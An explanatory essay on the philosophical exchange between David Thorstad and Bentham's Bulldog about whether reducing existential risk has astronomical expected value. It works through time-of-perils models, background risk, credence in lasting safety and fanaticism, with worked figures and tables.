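# Bentham's Bulldog and David Thorstad on the time of perils and the value of reducing existential risk

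## The argument in dispute and the texts that make up the exchange

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, and Matthew Adelstein, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, disagree about how much good people can do by making human extinction less likely. Some philosophers think that money spent on this can do many times more good than the same money spent on fighting disease or poverty. Thorstad has argued since 2022 that the calculations behind this view contain errors, and that correcting them greatly lowers the estimate, perhaps enough to change what a well-meaning donor should do. In December 2025 Bentham's Bulldog replied that the corrections are far too small to matter, and Thorstad answered later that month. Both assume much the same ethics for the purposes of the argument. They disagree about how to reason about futures that would be extraordinarily good but whose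 probability nobody knows.

### The case for preventing extinction

*Expected value* is a standard way to compare choices whose results are uncertain. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A rescue plan with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives, so on this measure it beats a plan that saves five people for certain. In insurance, the probabilities can come from statistics. Nobody has statistics on how often civilizations last a billion years, so the probabilities in this debate are mostly *credences*, the probabilities a person assigns to claims given what they know. People with the same evidence can hold different credences.

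An *existential risk*, in the definition that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that never ended might be an example of the latter. The models in this exchange count only extinction. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives three reasons for this restriction: many of the estimates he examines already have it, the value that remains after a catastrophe short of extinction may be comparatively small, and including such catastrophes would complicate the models considerably. He invites readers who dislike the simplification to read his conclusions as being about extinction only.

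Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit drew in 1984 between a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second many times worse, although the death tolls differ by only one percentage point, because survivors of the first could recover over some centuries and their descendants might flourish for a very long time. On this view, most of what extinction destroys is the lives of future people.

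People who accept this reasoning often go on to accept *longtermism*, the view that the best things we can do today are best mainly because of their effects on the far future. It has many supporters in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

Both writers discuss the same argument for reducing extinction risk. The future could hold a vast number of people with good lives, but it will hold none if humanity goes extinct. A good life adds value to the world whenever it occurs. So if an action cuts the probability of extinction by some small amount *p*, and *N* future lives depend on survival, the action gains *p* × *N* lives in expectation. When *N* is large enough, even a tiny *p* gives a product greater than any benefit to people alive now. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*,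 calls this argument "pretty simple", and its logic is hard to fault once *N* is fixed. Thorstad objects to what goes into *N* and questions whether the *p* that people can achieve is as small a change as it looks.

### Bostrom's two figures

The best-known values for *N* come from Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). One of them, which Bostrom presents as conservative, assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. A population of one billion people lives here for another billion years, after which the planet becomes less habitable. That makes 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years of human life. If each life lasts a hundred years, the total is 10^16 lives, or ten thousand trillion. (The notation 10^16 stands for a 1 followed by sixteen zeros, and each added zero is one *order of magnitude*, a factor of ten.)

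Bostrom reaches his largest figure, 10^52 lives, by dropping both restrictions. He assumes that our descendants spread through the reachable universe and that most future minds run as software on computers instead of in biological brains. Software minds could use the energy and matter of many star systems, and each would need much less of either than a human body does. The resulting figure is 36 orders of magnitude larger than the Earth-bound one. Almost all of that difference depends on technologies that do not exist, which is one reason the size of *N* is open to dispute.

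Bostrom uses the smaller figure for his most quoted calculation. Suppose that someone reduces existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10^-2 and a millionth of it is 10^-8, or one chance in a hundred million. The gain in expected lives is then

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8,

or a hundred million lives. With 10^52 in place of 10^16, the same reduction would be worth 10^44 lives.

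Bostrom's calculation works only if "reduce" means an absolute reduction. Thorstad distinguishes *absolute* reduction, which subtracts an amount from the risk, from *relative* reduction, which removes a fraction of it. A 20% cut to a risk of 30% leaves 10% on the absolute reading and 24% on the relative one. If the risk were 20% and somebody removed only one hundred-millionth *of that risk*, the probability would change by 0.2 × 10^-8 and the gain would be 20 million lives. That is still a lot of people, and Thorstad treats the distinction as mostly a matter of clarity. He objects more seriously to the assumption that the extra one-in-a-hundred-million chance is a chance of getting *all* 10^16 lives. For that many people to live, humanity has to escape extinction for the whole billion years, not just get through one dangerous episode near the beginning. Thorstad therefore calls Bostrom's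 claim misleading, though "not strictly speaking false". He also doubts that the Earth-bound scenario is conservative, since humanity might well die out much sooner than a billion years from now and its population could fall well below one billion.

Reasoning of this kind has led to large differences in estimated cost-effectiveness. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. He compares this with an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, both prominent longtermist philosophers, that early work to detect dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s cost fourteen cents per life saved in expectation. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that a dollar spent on detecting asteroids did as much good as about $36,000 spent on bed nets.

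### What Thorstad grants

The dispute is over what Thorstad calls the *astronomical value thesis*, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. One could reject it on many philosophical grounds, for example by denying that creating happy people makes the world better, giving less weight to the well-being of people who live later, or holding that we owe more to the victims of past injustice than to people who may never exist. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew accepts the longtermist's view of what is good and the consequentialist ethics, but argues that we should not simply choose whatever maximizes expected value, because a reasonable rule would be sensitive to risk and could give more weight to the worse outcomes.

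Thorstad takes none of these routes in his two papers. He accepts expected value as the guide to choice, in line with standard decision theory, and judges actions by how good their results are, which is the core of consequentialism. He also assumes *totalism*, the view that the value of a world is the sum of the well-being in it, so that every additional good life makes the world better. In *High risk, low reward* he describes the aim as meeting his opponent "on her own turf". An argument that succeeds under these assumptions should trouble committed longtermists, who can usually dismiss a critic whose ethics they do not share.

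There is also a tactical reason. Thorstad observes that it is hard for the other objections to succeed as long as saving future lives looks many orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. Duties to the living would need enormous extra weight to justify saving one life for $5,000 over saving one for fourteen cents. If the true ratio is closer to two to one, or favors the living, those duties have much more influence on the choice. So Thorstad does not need to show that reducing existential risk is worthless, and he does not try to. In *High risk, low reward* he allows that it may still be valuable, "but perhaps not astronomically so".

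These concessions are for the sake of argument, and they do not extend to infinite value. Some defenders of existential risk reduction suggest that human survival might produce infinite value, in which case no finite correction would matter. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad places this suggestion largely outside his topic and sketches three possible answers. Humans may be unable to produce infinite value because they can reach only a finite amount of space. Pursuing tiny chances of infinite value may give small probabilities too much weight. And the theory of decisions involving infinite value is so unsettled that it may be wise not to base practical conclusions on it.

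### The two writers

Thorstad studied philosophy at Harvard and then worked at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, a research centre that did much to develop longtermism as an academic subject. He writes on existential risk and bounded rationality (what is rational for agents with limited time and information), and he has a book manuscript called *Beyond longtermism*. In *New blog*, the post announcing the blog now called *Reflective Altruism*, Thorstad (2022) wrote that he liked many things about effective altruism, and that he wanted to criticize the views and practices he did not like in order to change them for the better.

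Bentham's Bulldog writes a philosophy blog on Substack, with long posts on ethics, infinity and probability puzzles in which one's own existence counts as evidence. He defends conclusions that many philosophers regard as reasons to reject a theory, including *fanaticism*, the view that any chance of a large enough good, however small the chance, is better than a sure, modest good. He considers Thorstad one of the more interesting critics of effective altruism and remarks approvingly that Thorstad is against malaria, "rather than against efforts to do something about it". He opened one of his own December posts by urging readers to give to an anti-malaria fundraiser.

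### The texts in order

The exchange proper took less than three weeks, but it draws on work that Thorstad had begun more than three years before.

- **March 2022.** Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and makes the case that high risk lowers the value of reducing risk. The Global Priorities Institute issued it as a working paper.
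- **2023.** A later version of that paper became *High risk, low reward*. The institute's page for the paper lists it as working paper 6-2023 and gives *Philosophy and Public Affairs* as the journal that published it.
- **May to July 2023.** Thorstad started a blog series on 27 May about errors in estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. Eevee and Thorstad (2023), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, brought the opening part to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 3 July. The full working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also appeared in July. The mistakes are a focus on cumulative instead of period risk, neglect of background risk, and neglect of how populations grow and shrink. The institute listed the paper as forthcoming in *Ethics*, and the journal published it in 2024 without "Three"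 in the title.
- **7 December 2025.** Bentham's Bulldog posted his reply to the Effective Altruism Forum as *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. On his own blog the same essay has a more playful title, *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"*.
- **10 December 2025.** Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that people who are unsure whether fanaticism is true should mostly act as though it were. The post does not mention Thorstad, but Thorstad's answer cites it.
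- **26 December 2025.** Thorstad (2025), in *The nontrivial probability gambit*, responds to both December posts, and also to the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who had made a similar criticism of his work.

Bentham's Bulldog chose the "mistakes" paper as his target, but that paper contains little about the *time of perils hypothesis*, on which existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level, and stay there, if humanity survives the next few centuries. Near the start of the paper, Thorstad acknowledges that accepting this hypothesis is one way to keep the value of reducing existential risk high despite his corrections. He then sets it aside, apart from a brief discussion towards the end, because he had dealt with it in his other paper.

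Bentham's Bulldog's "first and biggest" objection is that we should give some real credence to humanity reaching "a state where the odds of extinction per century are approximately zero". He does not use the phrase "time of perils", and strictly speaking he needs only the half of that hypothesis about lasting safety later on. But Thorstad, whom he is answering, starts by assuming that present risk is high, and given that assumption, the claim about later safety is nearly equivalent to the full hypothesis. His main reply therefore relies on an exception that Thorstad had already noted. Thorstad gives his reasons for doubting that exception in *High risk, low reward*, which the post never discusses.

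The reply can still be a good one, because setting a hypothesis aside does not show that it has no chance of being true, and an expected value calculation has to give it some probability, even if very small. But the "mistakes" paper alone cannot settle whether the reply succeeds, since the arguments that bear most directly on it are in Thorstad's earlier work, which began in 2022.

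## Thorstad's case that high risk lowers the value of reducing risk

People who want to reduce existential risk often begin by stressing how large it is. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median respondent to a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference put the chance of extinction by then at 19%. Thorstad rounds such estimates to 20% and calls the view that risk this century is about that high *existential risk pessimism*. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that across a range of models, pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk, even though we usually have more reason to deal with a probable threat than an improbable one. A civilization that faces a 20% risk every century will probably not last long, so getting it through this century gains less than one might think.

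### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from what he calls the Simple Model, which he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Every century carries the same probability of extinction, *r*. Nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

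v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% this comes to 4v, or four centuries like the present one. At 0.1% it is 999v.

Now suppose that some action X removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves all later risk as it was. A 10% cut (f = 0.1) would lower a 20% risk to 18%. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr, here two percentage points. Survival brings the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or simply v/r. The value of the action is the product:

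V[X] = fr × v/r = fv.

The value of the 10% cut does not depend on the level of risk. If the risk is 20%, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v. If the risk is 2%, the cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but the future is worth 50v. The gain is 0.1v in both cases. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth no more than v.

One century of human life is still worth a great deal, so a large enough cut in risk would be very valuable. But a donor can reduce the risk only slightly, and in this model the value of the future is no longer astronomical enough to make a slight reduction very valuable. Thorstad gives the example of an action that lowers the risk by one trillionth. It is worth about a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

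The pessimist's case for reducing risk is even weaker if we compare equal cuts in percentage points, as one might argue we should, since halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 2% risk. Each percentage point of survival is worth more when the expected future is longer, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if the risk is 0.2%.

### Growing value and lasting cuts

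The assumption that every century is equally good is too pessimistic, since later centuries may have more people who live longer and better lives. Thorstad therefore lets the value of each century grow over time. Under linear growth the tenth century is worth ten times the present one, under quadratic growth a hundred times, and under cubic growth a thousand times. Cubic growth might describe a civilization that spreads through space at a steady speed in all directions, because the volume it occupies would grow with the cube of time.

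If risk is 20% per century, the 10% cut is now worth 0.5v under linear growth, 4.5v under quadratic growth and 60.5v under cubic growth. If risk is 0.2%, it is worth 50v, about 50,000v and about 75 million v respectively. Growth raises the value of the cut at both levels of risk, but far more at the lower one, because most of the added value lies in later centuries that humanity is unlikely to reach if risk is high. In the cubic model, for example, the tenth century is worth 1,000v, but at 20% risk per century humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving to the end of it.

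These figures depend on growth starting slowly. Suppose instead that every century after this one were worth a billion times as much as the present, perhaps because our descendants had learned to use far more of the sun's energy. With the risk still at 20%, the 10% cut would then be worth about 80 million v. Thorstad does not model such a jump, but he gives reasons to doubt that rapid expansion will begin soon. Demographers project a shrinking population, and settlers would have to be remarkably intent on colonizing to set off in every direction at once. He also considers exponential growth, which makes the expected value of the future infinite once growth outpaces extinction. At a 20% risk, that takes growth of only 25% a century. He replies that no economist expects exponential growth to continue forever. If income per person grew at 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110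 centuries.

Another way to depart from the Simple Model is to suppose that we can lower risk in later centuries too. Thorstad finds this plausible for the near future, since an institution founded today might last several hundred years. But removing all risk for the next ten centuries is worth only 10*v* if the old risk then returns. Even a 10% cut in every future century is worth just five-ninths of *v* when the risk starts at 20%. A 90% cut in every century is worth no more than 45*v*, because at the remaining risk of 2% a century most civilizations would still end within a few thousand years.

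### A short dangerous period

What the pessimist needs is for risk to fall much further than that, and Thorstad's last model lets it. Humanity faces a high risk *r* for *N* centuries (*N* no longer stands for a number of lives) and, if it survives them, a much lower *post-peril risk*, r_l, in every century afterwards. A future that begins in safety is worth V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l, by the same reasoning as before. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

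V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_SAFE.

(Thorstad's penultimate draft prints V[W], the value of the world, on the left. Its appendix, like the working paper that Thorstad issued in 2022, shows that he means V[X].)

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and can never exceed *v*. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. With a 10% cut, a 20% risk per century, two dangerous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.01% per century, V_SAFE is 0.9999/0.0001, or 9,999*v*. The first term is then 0.1 × (1 − 0.64)*v* = 0.036*v*, and the second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999*v*, or just under 160*v*. An action worth a tenth of a century in the Simple Model is therefore worth about 160 centuries here, before any allowance for growth.

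Thorstad repeats the calculation for other lengths of peril and other levels of later risk:

| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(At one point his text pairs the 160v with a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula both give 16v at that level.)

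The value is high only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the value of the 10% cut falls back to 0.1v even at the lowest later risk in the table, because humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving that long. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die whatever he does and would do better to enjoy the time he has.

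The conditions also trade off against each other. At a 20% risk per century, ten more centuries of danger reduce the value about as much as a tenfold rise in the post-peril risk. If the danger lasted 20 centuries, the value could still be near 290v, provided the later risk fell to one in a million.

This last model also limits the claim that pessimism about risk lowers the value of reducing it. With two dangerous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, the 10% cut is worth 160v to somebody who puts the present risk at 20% and about 20v to somebody who puts it at 2%, because 10% of a smaller risk is a smaller reduction. If both people consider a cut of the same number of percentage points, it is worth less to the pessimist, but by less than a fifth. High risk weakens the case for reducing it mainly if the risk stays high, so Thorstad's argument depends on whether we have good reason to expect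 the risk to fall.

### Three reasons to expect a fall, and Thorstad's doubts

Pessimists usually think risk is high because people have invented technologies with new destructive power. Thorstad points out that future technologies will probably be even more powerful, which by itself suggests that risk will rise. Pessimists therefore need to explain how humanity will get control of these technologies, and to reach the bottom row of the table, that control has to cut the risk by a factor of 2,000.

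The astronomer Carl Sagan, whose phrase "time of perils" Thorstad adopts, hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Ord develops the idea by treating humanity as a single agent, now in its youth, that may acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity as it matures. Thorstad mainly objects that neither says much about why this should happen or how it would reduce risk by so much. He considers unity and patience in particular. Uniting the world's nations would multiply a government's stake in human survival by twenty at most, because a government that now cares for 5% of the world's people would then care for all of them. More patient institutions, such as citizens' assemblies that represent future generations, may help somewhat, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

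Voters do limit how patient a government can be, but the limit on what unity could achieve is less well supported. It is based on how much more a government would have at stake, and risk need not fall in proportion to that increase. It also leaves out the dangers that rivalry creates, such as nuclear war, which a united humanity might no longer face.

Thorstad rates an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more highly. *Existential risk and growth* (2020) borrows an idea from environmental economics. Societies pollute more as they grow, but may start to clean up once they are rich, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In Aschenbrenner's model, some workers produce consumer goods and others produce safety. Risk rises with consumption and falls with safety. He proves that, under a range of conditions, a society that divides its workers in the best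 way will move them into safety fast enough to drive risk towards zero, with a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

Thorstad has two doubts about the model. First, it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists worry mostly about engineered diseases and AI, which become more dangerous as technology advances. Technology drives both halves of Aschenbrenner's economy, so his proofs do not apply if it is also the source of risk. Safety research can itself be dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes research on deflecting asteroids because people could use the same methods to steer one towards Earth. Thorstad also doubts that real societies will divide their resources in the best way. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer others to pay for it, and elections reward quick results. This second doubt is hard for pessimists to dismiss, since they themselves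 complain that the world spends far too little on reducing existential risk.

The remaining argument is that humanity will be safer once it lives on many planets. Thorstad agrees that this would protect against natural disasters, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad thinks nearby settlements would offer little protection against the larger dangers, since a machine that had taken control of Earth would hardly be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements many light years apart might be safe from one another, but he expects it would take many millennia to establish them, which would make the dangerous period too long for the argument to work.

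### Replies from Shulman and Rendall

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, gives a much more hopeful forecast in a comment responding to a different essay, *The discount rate is not zero*. Pablo dates the comment to 2 September 2022 in *Duration of the time of perils*, and another reader copied it beneath the forum version of Thorstad's paper. Shulman thinks that if civilization survives, the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters and the effects of nuclear winter, and cheap detection and sterilization to stop engineered diseases. Local production would let industry regrow after a disruption, and space settlement would limit the reach of any single disaster. AI systems that share human aims would block hostile ones, and could enforce treaties against weapons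 of mass destruction for billions of years.

Most of this list concerns dangers that Thorstad's pessimist already considers small. The entries on disease and AI matter most, and Shulman asserts each in a single line. A commenter in the original thread asked why friendly AI should reliably defeat every hostile rival, and suggested that this danger alone might be 1–5% a century. The reply was that trillions of friendly systems would already be using the available resources, so a newcomer would be vastly outnumbered and have no room to grow. A further comment gave an estimate of about one in a million per century for the eventual risk, leaving aside exotic possibilities such as someone switching off a simulation we live in. With three dangerous centuries at 20%, a later risk that low would make Thorstad's 10% cut worth about 12,800v.

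Shulman's other point, which does not depend on his list, is that we should average the chances of survival rather than the rates of risk. Suppose we think it equally likely that the risk is 20% in every century and that it is 0.01% in every century. Humanity's chance of lasting a hundred centuries is then close to one half, because it will almost certainly last that long if the low figure is correct. Averaging the two rates would instead give a constant risk of about 10% per century, and a chance of roughly one in 38,000. Uncertainty about the rate therefore reduces the value of the future by a fixed factor, while a known high rate reduces it more with every century. Thorstad and his critics went on to dispute how much credence the low figure deserves.

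Matthew Rendall answered Thorstad in two forum posts in April 2024. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) argues that not every settlement has to be safe. Some settlers would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, and might cut off communication to keep out hostile AI. Even if only a few such groups survived, the future could be very long. Commenters replied that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could also send probes across the solar system, and that a young colony would probably depend on Earth for supplies. Those objections apply to early settlements, which a pessimist has to rely on if the dangerous period is to be short. Chappell disputes the timetable in *x-risk agnosticism*, saying that he cannot imagine being so confident about the limits of technology even a few centuries from now.

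Rendall makes the more damaging criticism in his second post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*. He distinguishes dangers that we face repeatedly, such as asteroids and nuclear war, from dangers that come with a single transition. The arrival of AI more capable than humans might kill everyone, but if humanity survives it, we may never face that danger again. Assuming a constant risk means counting this danger as though it recurred every century. If much of the 20% comes from a transition, risk will fall afterwards without any growth in wisdom or change in spending. Thorstad could answer that later inventions will bring their own transitions, which is a fair reason to doubt that the fall would be deep or permanent. Rendall accepts that it would have to be permanent. He estimates a five or ten percent chance that something will secure our long-term survival, but told a commenter that this was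 just his subjective judgement.

### The argument that Thorstad leaves aside

Rendall's "something" includes AI, and so do the most important items on Shulman's list. In footnote 7 of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentions the argument that AI may end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He does not address the argument because it depends on conceptual and empirical questions that he thinks are hard to treat in a paper.

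That is a reasonable limit for one paper, but it leaves out a lot. Ord attributes more than half of his one-in-six estimate to AI, so many pessimists already believe that AI will become powerful enough to determine whether humanity survives. They can hardly consider it unlikely that AI will be powerful enough to protect people, though nobody might be able to direct such an AI to do so. Rendall says the omission puts "a big asterisk" on Thorstad's argument.

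Chappell reports that Thorstad finds the suggestion that superintelligent AI might radically improve safety "gag-inducingly counterintuitive", and calls this reaction a failure of imagination. *High risk, low reward* contains neither the phrase nor a verdict on the suggestion. Chappell's own example is a benevolent AI that watches the whole world for threats and deals with them far better than human police can. He says this possibility deserves some credence, but does not say it is likely. Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to advanced AI when he argues that lasting safety is possible.

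## Bentham's Bulldog's reply of December 2025

In the "mistakes" paper, Thorstad takes published estimates of the value of preventing extinction and corrects them for things he thinks they leave out. His first two corrections concern how long humanity can expect to last, and the third concerns how many people will be alive during that time. Bentham's Bulldog answers the first two together and the third separately. He accepts that all three could lower the estimates somewhat, but denies that the reduction is large enough to matter.

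### Cumulative risk and background risk

The first mistake, according to Thorstad, is to reason about *cumulative risk*, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a very long span. People can mainly change *period risk*, the chance of a catastrophe in one particular century. Bostrom's Earth-bound future lasts ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long at a constant risk *r*, (1 − r)^10,000,000 must be at least 10^-8, so *r* can be no higher than about 1.8 in a million. The working paper gives 1.6 in a million. That is about 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's 20%, so Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's reduction in risk is enormous, though it seems tiny. Keeping risk so low would also take remarkable discipline. If one generation runs a one-in-ten risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run none to bring the average down to one in a million.

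Ord objected to this conclusion in comments on the forum version of Thorstad's paper. He argued that Bostrom needs some chance that risk will fall to a very low level, but the action he is valuing only has to help humanity survive until then, not cause the fall. Dan Keys made the same point in a comment on the post by Eevee and Thorstad. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion years. To raise the overall chance by 10^-8, we would only need to raise the first figure from 1% to 1.01%, without changing the second. Ord and Keys are right, but the example also supports part of Thorstad's complaint, because the near-term improvement is one in ten thousand, which is 10,000 times larger than the figure Bostrom gives.

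The second mistake is to ignore *background risk*, the risk from every source other than the one an action reduces. Thorstad's example is Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's 2017 estimate of the value of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise support ten billion people for another million years, so extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 life-years. In their most favourable case, the biological risk is 2% per century, so the programme saves 0.02 × 0.01 × 10^16 = 2 × 10^12 life-years in expectation, at 12.5 cents each.

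Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, so that people who escape a biological disaster may soon die of something else. The cost per life-year rises to $50, even if the programme cuts biological risk in every future century. If it does so only in this century, which Thorstad thinks more realistic, it saves 10^12 × 0.0002/0.2 = 10^9 life-years and the cost is $250. He puts the best global health charities at about $100 per life-year. A programme that had looked 800 times better than they are now looks two and a half times worse, and under Millett and Snyder-Beattie's two other methods of estimating biological risk it costs at least $35,000 per life-year. With a total risk of 1% per century, however, the best case costs only about $25. (Thorstad's table has $13, but that requires the biological risk to be larger than the total.)

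The cost has risen by a factor of 2,000 solely because the survivors are now expected to have fewer centuries. Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave them 10,000, whereas if risk stays at 20% per century, people who get through this century can expect five, counting this one. Ord had reason to say that he could not see how the second mistake differed much from the first. He also thought it more contentious to assume that risk stays high than to give humanity the lifespan of a typical species. The nautilus family has lasted 500 million years, and a 1-in-400 chance of matching it would be enough to justify the million-year average. That comparison shows that living things can survive natural hazards for a very long time, but it is weaker evidence about a species that can engineer diseases.

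### A small chance of lasting safety

Bentham's Bulldog accepts the arithmetic of cumulative risk. In his own example, an extinction risk of only 0.001% per thousand years would still leave humanity just a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years. But he objects that nobody knows the rate. Very advanced AI might bring the risk close to zero for billions of years, and he thinks the odds of this are "not trivial". An expected value calculation has to include that possibility alongside the dangerous futures.

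He then works through some deliberately unfavourable numbers. He supposes there is only a 10% chance that such safety is possible and, if it is possible and we prevent one catastrophe, only a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it. Together these make preventing the catastrophe 100 times less valuable than if it guaranteed safety. He takes Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future lives and supposes it has a 0.01% chance of being right, which gives 10^48 expected lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by 10^-20 would then add 10^28 expected lives, or 10^26 after dividing by 100.

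Most of that total comes from the 10^52. With Bostrom's Earth-bound figure of 10^16 lives, a reduction of 10^-20 would be worth a ten-thousandth of a life before the discount. But nobody needs to defend so tiny a reduction, and even the Earth-bound case remains strong after the discount of 100. Bostrom's own reduction of 10^-8 would be worth a million lives instead of a hundred million. Saving a million lives with bed nets would cost about $5 billion at GiveWell's price, so the reduction would be the better purchase if it cost less than that. If the two 10% figures are reasonable, Thorstad's first two corrections do not defeat the argument for reducing extinction risk. Bentham's Bulldog introduces both figures as suppositions, though, and says little about why they should not be far lower.

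Joe Benton had already answered Thorstad this way in July 2023, commenting on the same post as Keys. He proposed a model with ten dangerous centuries followed by a much safer period. He divided the result by 20 to allow for the chance that the model was wrong, and still got a very large number.

Neither Thorstad nor Bentham's Bulldog calculates how much somebody with a small credence in lasting safety should value reducing risk, but Thorstad's time of perils formula can be used to do so. Suppose that a 10% cut is made in this century's risk, that the risk is 20% per century and that there are two dangerous centuries. If the time of perils hypothesis is true and the post-peril risk is one in 10,000, the cut is worth 160v. If the hypothesis is false, and the Simple Model is assumed to apply instead, the cut is worth 0.1v. Somebody with a 1% credence in the hypothesis should therefore value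 the cut at 0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 1.7v. The middle column of the table shows the value at lower levels of post-peril risk with the credence held at 1%, and the last column shows the value when the credence falls in the same proportion as the risk.

| Post-peril risk per century | Value if credence stays at 1% | Value if credence falls with the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.7v | 1.7v (credence 1%) |
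| 1 in 100,000 | 16v | 1.7v (credence 0.1%) |
| 1 in a million | 160v | 1.7v (credence 0.01%) |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,600v | 1.7v (credence 0.001%) |

A 1% credence in moderate safety makes the cut in risk 17 times more valuable than in the Simple Model, a real but not astronomical gain. The same credence in extreme safety makes it 16,000 times more valuable. The value therefore depends more on how fast the probability shrinks as the safety we imagine becomes more complete than on whether we give lasting safety some probability.

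### Whether probability falls as fast as value rises

Bentham's Bulldog thinks it very unlikely that the two would cancel out. In an appendix, he objects to any argument on which a quantity might be enormous but its probability falls in proportion to its size. One example is the philosopher Michael Huemer's response to the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands tails and gives you 2^N units of well-being, where *N* is the number of flips. There is a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Huemer replies that nobody could provide the largest prizes, and that the probability of receiving a prize falls faster than the prizes grow. Bentham's Bulldog answers that even a one-in-a-million chance that the game is genuine would make its expected value infinite, so Huemer would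 have to give that possibility a probability of exactly zero.

His other example concerns the *self-indication assumption*, on which your existence is evidence for theories that contain more people you might have been. A theory with ten times as many such people gets ten times the support. This seems to imply we should be certain that the universe is infinite. The physicist Ken Olum suggested that larger universes are more complicated and so initially less probable, which would cancel the effect. Bentham's Bulldog sees no reason why a universe with twice as much in it should start out exactly half as probable. And if we have any doubt about Olum's rule, we should give an infinite universe some initial probability, and the evidence of our existence then outweighs everything else.

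He applies the same reasoning to Thorstad. If we are at all unsure that probability falls in proportion to value, we should give some credence to the possibility that it falls more slowly, and that possibility will account for most of the expected value. The last row of the table gives an example. Someone who is 99% sure that the right credence in a one-in-ten-million risk is 0.001%, but allows a 1% chance that it is 1%, has an overall credence of about 0.011%. The cut in risk is then worth about 18v, ten times what the rule alone implies.

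This is a good argument against anyone who relies on exact cancellation, but Thorstad does not. At a constant risk, the probability of a long future falls much faster than its value rises. At a 20% risk, for example, doubling a future from ten centuries to twenty makes it about nine times less likely. He can also allow that the risk might not be constant, as long as the credence in extreme safety is small enough. The two examples in the appendix are harder to answer because they involve infinite quantities, which outweigh any doubt short of certainty. A finite future outweighs a doubt only if it is large enough, so somebody has to estimate the doubt. In the last row of the table, the doubt multiplied the value by only ten.

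The commenter Arepo raised a more practical objection beneath the post. In ordinary life, expected payoffs often decline as the offered rewards get larger, and Arepo saw no reason why this pattern should not extend to astronomically large rewards. For example, a stranger's promise of ten million dollars is usually worth less than a stranger's promise of ten dollars. That gives us some reason for suspicion, but the analogy is loose because strangers have a motive to exaggerate, and the size of the reachable universe doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

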